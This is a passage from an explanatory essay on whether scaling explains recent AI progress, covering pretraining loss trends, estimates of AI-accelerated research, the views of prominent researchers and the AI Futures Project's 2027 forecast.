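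Some of the break may also be an artefact. The blogger thezvi mentions a concern, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are each harder to predict, so the change could have hidden real progress. The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned a measure based on code, because recent models train on more code. Ivanov's results for open models were much the same whether he measured loss on code or on web text, which reduces Ord's worry but doesn't eliminate it.

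None of this shows that loss causes particular abilities. Pachocki accepts that nobody could have said beforehand what a model would be able to do at a loss of 0.76. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin had asked supporters of scaling to name the abilities in advance, which he still hasn't done. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a developer could deliberately make a model's loss a poor guide to its abilities. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text terribly but could still be very capable.

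Google DeepMind attributes more of its own progress to compute. In October 2026, Decrypt reported, the company said its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up from AI, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. "Organisational investment" could include a good deal of research, so the result can't be clearly attributed to compute alone. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

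METR's investigators estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI's work on research probably explained most of the increase, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that the increase may be a later version of the twofold speed-up OpenAI's models had in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. The three explanations are compatible, and METR had access to internal evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version.

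### What researchers expect

In a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. This figure, which people often cite against scaling, depends on what the respondents counted as current. Reasoning models were only a few months old, and someone thinking of larger versions of GPT-4 could have answered "unlikely" and been right about GPT-4.5 without having any view on what reinforcement learning would add.

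Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was one of the strongest believers in scale and is the clearest case of someone changing his mind. In December 2024 he told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field had returned to an age of research. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform the models, mainly because they generalise much worse than people. OpenAI's loss record partly contradicts him, since pretraining began to produce gains again soon afterwards. It also partly supports him if, as gw thinks, those gains came from two years of accumulated research.

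Sutton disappointed people who had taken *The Bitter Lesson* as an endorsement of large language models. He told Patel in September 2025 that these models imitate what people say without having goals of their own or learning from what happens to them. He wants systems that keep learning from experience for as long as they run. Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked is a step towards this. But most models still stop learning when training ends, so the systems of 2026 don't meet his requirement even when they succeed at their tasks.

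LeCun hasn't changed his position. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build systems that learn world models from video and other sensory data. His main objection is that text leaves out most of what an animal knows about the physical world. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence against any suggestion that a system without such knowledge can't reason, but it doesn't answer his objection, because number theory has so little to do with the physical world.

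Chollet had long argued that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and that language models mostly retrieve patterns they have stored. He called o3's result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but it didn't change his opinion of scale. He took it as proof that progress needs new ideas, because training bigger versions of the same architecture on more data had failed on his puzzles for five years.

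Naam was already arguing in essays from the mid-2010s that intelligence has diminishing returns, because many problems get harder much faster than computers improve. In November 2026 he accepted that AI is impressive and that benchmark scores have risen exponentially, but disputed that work inside the companies had kept pace. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which is quick by most standards. But Naam argued that the tasks agents could do reliably were still short, and had lengthened much more slowly than in the forecasts.

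The shortest well-known forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which published the "AI 2027" scenario in 2025. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026, all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Before this update, even the author with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance that such AI would exist before 2029. The authors now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

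The main evidence for this forecast is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, though people often take the forecast as support for scaling. Its authors expect AI to find better methods and use them to build its successors. Pachocki likewise expects that AI could bring a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, similar to the one in mathematics. Both forecasts could be right even if more compute alone would never bring the deep learning of 2026 to human-level understanding.
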